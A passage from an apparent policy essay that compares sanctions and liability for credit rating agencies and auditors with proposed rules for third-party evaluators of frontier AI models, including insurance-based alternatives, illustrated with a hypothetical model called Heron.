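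The SEC has used narrower penalties for rating agencies. In 2013 it barred Egan-Jones, a small agency, from issuing officially recognized ratings of asset-backed and government securities for at least 18 months, because the agency had misstated its experience. In 2015 it barred S&P for a year from rating one common type of commercial mortgage security. An AI regulator could likewise suspend the biology work of an IVO that missed the hole in Heron's filters, while letting the IVO's cybersecurity team continue.

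### California's two lists

Under SB 813, California would judge evaluators by their conduct rather than by how the models turned out. The state must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, officials must consider matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, incompetence and cybersecurity lapses. A careful IVO that missed an obscure flaw would face much less risk than under the federal bill.

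Registered auditors face a heavier penalty under AB 1405. According to CalMatters, people will be able to report misconduct to the state from 2029, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would end the auditor's business in state compliance audits. An IVO that loses only its designation could presumably stay on the registry and keep selling audits, but without the state's endorsement of its expertise.

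AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. That could help a great deal, since a junior tester may be the only person who knows that the evaluator skipped part of Heron's review. But an employee can't report a weakness that the whole team has overlooked. Judging evaluators by their conduct is fairer than judging them by results, but it works only if someone regularly examines that conduct. CalMatters' summary of the bill mentions no routine inspections.

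### Suing an auditor or a rating agency

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue an auditor whose opinion appeared in a registration statement with materially false accounts. Suppose a company invents some of its sales, an investor pays $20 a share in the offering, and the price falls to $8 when the truth comes out. The investor can claim $12 a share from the auditor, minus any part of the fall that the auditor proves had another cause.

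The auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts, rather than the investor having to prove that the auditor lied or was careless. This defense gives auditors a reason to do thorough work and keep a record of it, and protects those who did both but were fooled anyway. It would be a sensible addition to the FRONTIER Act's revocation rule.

Rating agencies long avoided this kind of liability. They argued that a rating was an opinion about the future, protected by the First Amendment like a newspaper editorial, and US courts often agreed. An SEC rule from the early 1980s also exempted recognized agencies from section 11.

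The opinion defense has limits. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings the agencies had given only to a select group of investors. In 2012 an Australian court held S&P liable for giving its highest rating to a complex product that lost more than 90 percent of its value. The judge decided that no reasonably competent agency would have rated it so highly, and an appeals court upheld the ruling. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can violate section 11 if leaving out facts makes it misleading. An AI evaluator who wrote that "in our opinion" Heron's filters were adequate, without mentioning that nobody had tested split-up requests, could be liable for the same reason under a law modeled on section 11.

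### The agencies' refusal in 2010

Congress tried to put rating agencies in the same position as auditors. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the agencies' exemption from section 11 on July 22, 2010. From then on, an issuer could include a rating in its registration statement only with the agency's written consent, and an agency that consented could be sued like any other expert.

The large agencies refused to consent. SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to disclose the ratings on which a sale depended. Issuers couldn't do so without the agencies' consent, so the public market for new deals froze. Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help, and the SEC's staff agreed the same day not to take action against issuers that left the ratings out. The relief was due to last six months, but in November the staff extended it with no end date.

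Investors could still get the ratings elsewhere, so the agencies kept their business and avoided the liability. This worked because the market couldn't operate without them and officials wouldn't let it stop. Auditors have accepted section 11 liability since 1933, but AI evaluators look more like the agencies, because there are few of them and one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO begins only after the Commerce Department has licensed one that has capacity for a client, so the duty would never take effect if liability deterred every applicant.

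### What S&P and Moody's paid

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 under a 1989 law against fraud affecting banks, seeking $5 billion. It accused the agency of lying about the independence and objectivity of its ratings, which avoided the argument that the ratings were opinions. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It paid another $125 million to California's public pension fund. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million.

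These were large sums for the agencies, but they came roughly a decade after the worst ratings, and both agencies are still in business. The two government settlements total about $2.24 billion. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund estimated that investors would lose $2.7 trillion on US loans and securities, so the agencies paid less than a tenth of 1 percent of that. The agencies were far from the only cause of those losses, but it's hard to believe that the prospect of a penalty this size, a decade later, would have changed an analyst's mind in 2006.

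### Immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Its only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If Heron's IVO skipped the filter tests out of laziness and a pathogen killed 200 people, their families probably couldn't sue it. If the IVO knowingly lied and Heron then caused $2 billion of damage to computer networks without injuring anyone, the networks' owners couldn't sue it either.

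The protection covers only catastrophic risks as the bill defines them, so an IVO could face an ordinary negligence suit over a smaller accident but be immune after a huge one. Some protection is reasonable, given what happened in 2010, but this goes too far. A cap on liability would keep evaluators in business without excusing deliberate lies. Germany, for example, caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company at €16 million. It raised the cap from €4 million after the Wirecard fraud.

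### When the damage exceeds the evaluator's assets

Even without immunity, lawsuits would do little to deter carelessness about the largest risks. Arthur Andersen also audited WorldCom, a phone company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud. WorldCom's investors recovered more than $6 billion, mostly from banks, but only $65 million from Andersen, which had hardly any business left by then.

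Suppose Heron's evaluator has $50 million in assets and could save $2 million by skipping some tests. Skipping them would raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The tests are worth doing, because they prevent an expected loss of $10 million. But the evaluator can't lose more than it has, so skipping them adds only $50,000 to its expected liability.

Now suppose its license is worth $80 million in future profits, and that inspectors have a 1-in-5 chance of noticing the missing tests.

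| Penalty for skipping the tests | Size | Chance of paying it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit after a disaster | $50 million | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss of license after a disaster | $80 million | 1 in 1,000 | $80,000 |
| Fine after an inspection | $12 million | 1 in 5 | $2.4 million |

An evaluator that cared only about money would skip the tests unless it faced inspections. The threat of a lawsuit alone would be enough to make it run them only if it had $2 billion in assets. Most evaluators care about more than money, and several AI evaluators are nonprofits founded to reduce these risks. But a law also has to work for evaluators that enter the business later, which may care only about money. The inspection penalty also doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster, since the inspector only needs to show that the evaluator skipped tests it should have run.

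### Making insurers pay

Weil wants insurers, which have much more money to lose, to take over most of an IVO's role in judging AI risk. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged the risk would have to pay the claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists to test Heron, charge more if the filters were weak, and refuse to renew the policy until the developer repaired them.

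The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay, both of which it already knows how to do. It would not have to decide which models were safe. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new review.

Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they were paying for buildings burned down by faulty wiring, and US car insurers still fund crash-safety ratings. But insurers don't always monitor their customers. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed participants in the market for insurance that covers company directors against lawsuits, and found that insurers did very little to improve the companies' behavior. Weil accepts that having money at stake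 isn't enough without well-designed rules, including one that makes the developer bear part of each loss.

The lack of past losses makes premiums hard to set. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of a loss record, and that they can charge extra when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Weil's answer is fair for moderate risks, but the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from certain policies.

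Correlated losses are harder to insure. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year, expects about ten fires a year and will seldom see more than 20. If one flaw in Heron had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of harming 10,000 companies at once, the average number of claims would be the same. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and could fail in the year when all 10,000 companies claimed.

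Insurers protect themselves by limiting how much a policy will pay, so the premium doesn't reflect the full cost of the largest disasters. If Heron's insurer will pay no more than $1 billion, for example, the premium won't reflect losses above that amount.

| Loss in one year | Chance | Expected loss to victims | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million | $1 million |
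| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Total | | $101 million | $1.1 million |

The premium would reflect only about 1 percent of the expected harm. The insurer would have good reason to prevent the smaller accident but hardly any reason to spend money preventing the larger one.

Weil concedes this point but argues that many precautions, such as containing models during tests, reduce both kinds of loss. That is probably true of hacking, where small incidents resemble large ones. The argument is less convincing for Heron's biology filters, because a weakness there might cause no insured losses until it caused an enormous one.

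To increase the money available, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster at any one of them. The nuclear industry already does this. After a serious accident at one US reactor, operators could owe up to about $160 million for each reactor they run, or roughly $15 billion across some 95 reactors. There are far fewer frontier developers, so each would have to owe billions to create a fund of the same size. The government could cover losses beyond that, as it does for terrorism under a program capped at $100 billion a year. But that cap is less than 1 percent of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate Weil cites.

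Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that could have happened. This would punish a developer while it could still pay. But the court would need to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and evaluators can't reliably provide that estimate. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so a near miss that cost its victim $1 million might lead to an award of only a few million dollars.

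For the extreme risks, Weil would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. Officials would then need enough expertise to recognize a bad assessment and would have to inspect the insurers' evaluators much as the PCAOB inspects auditors.
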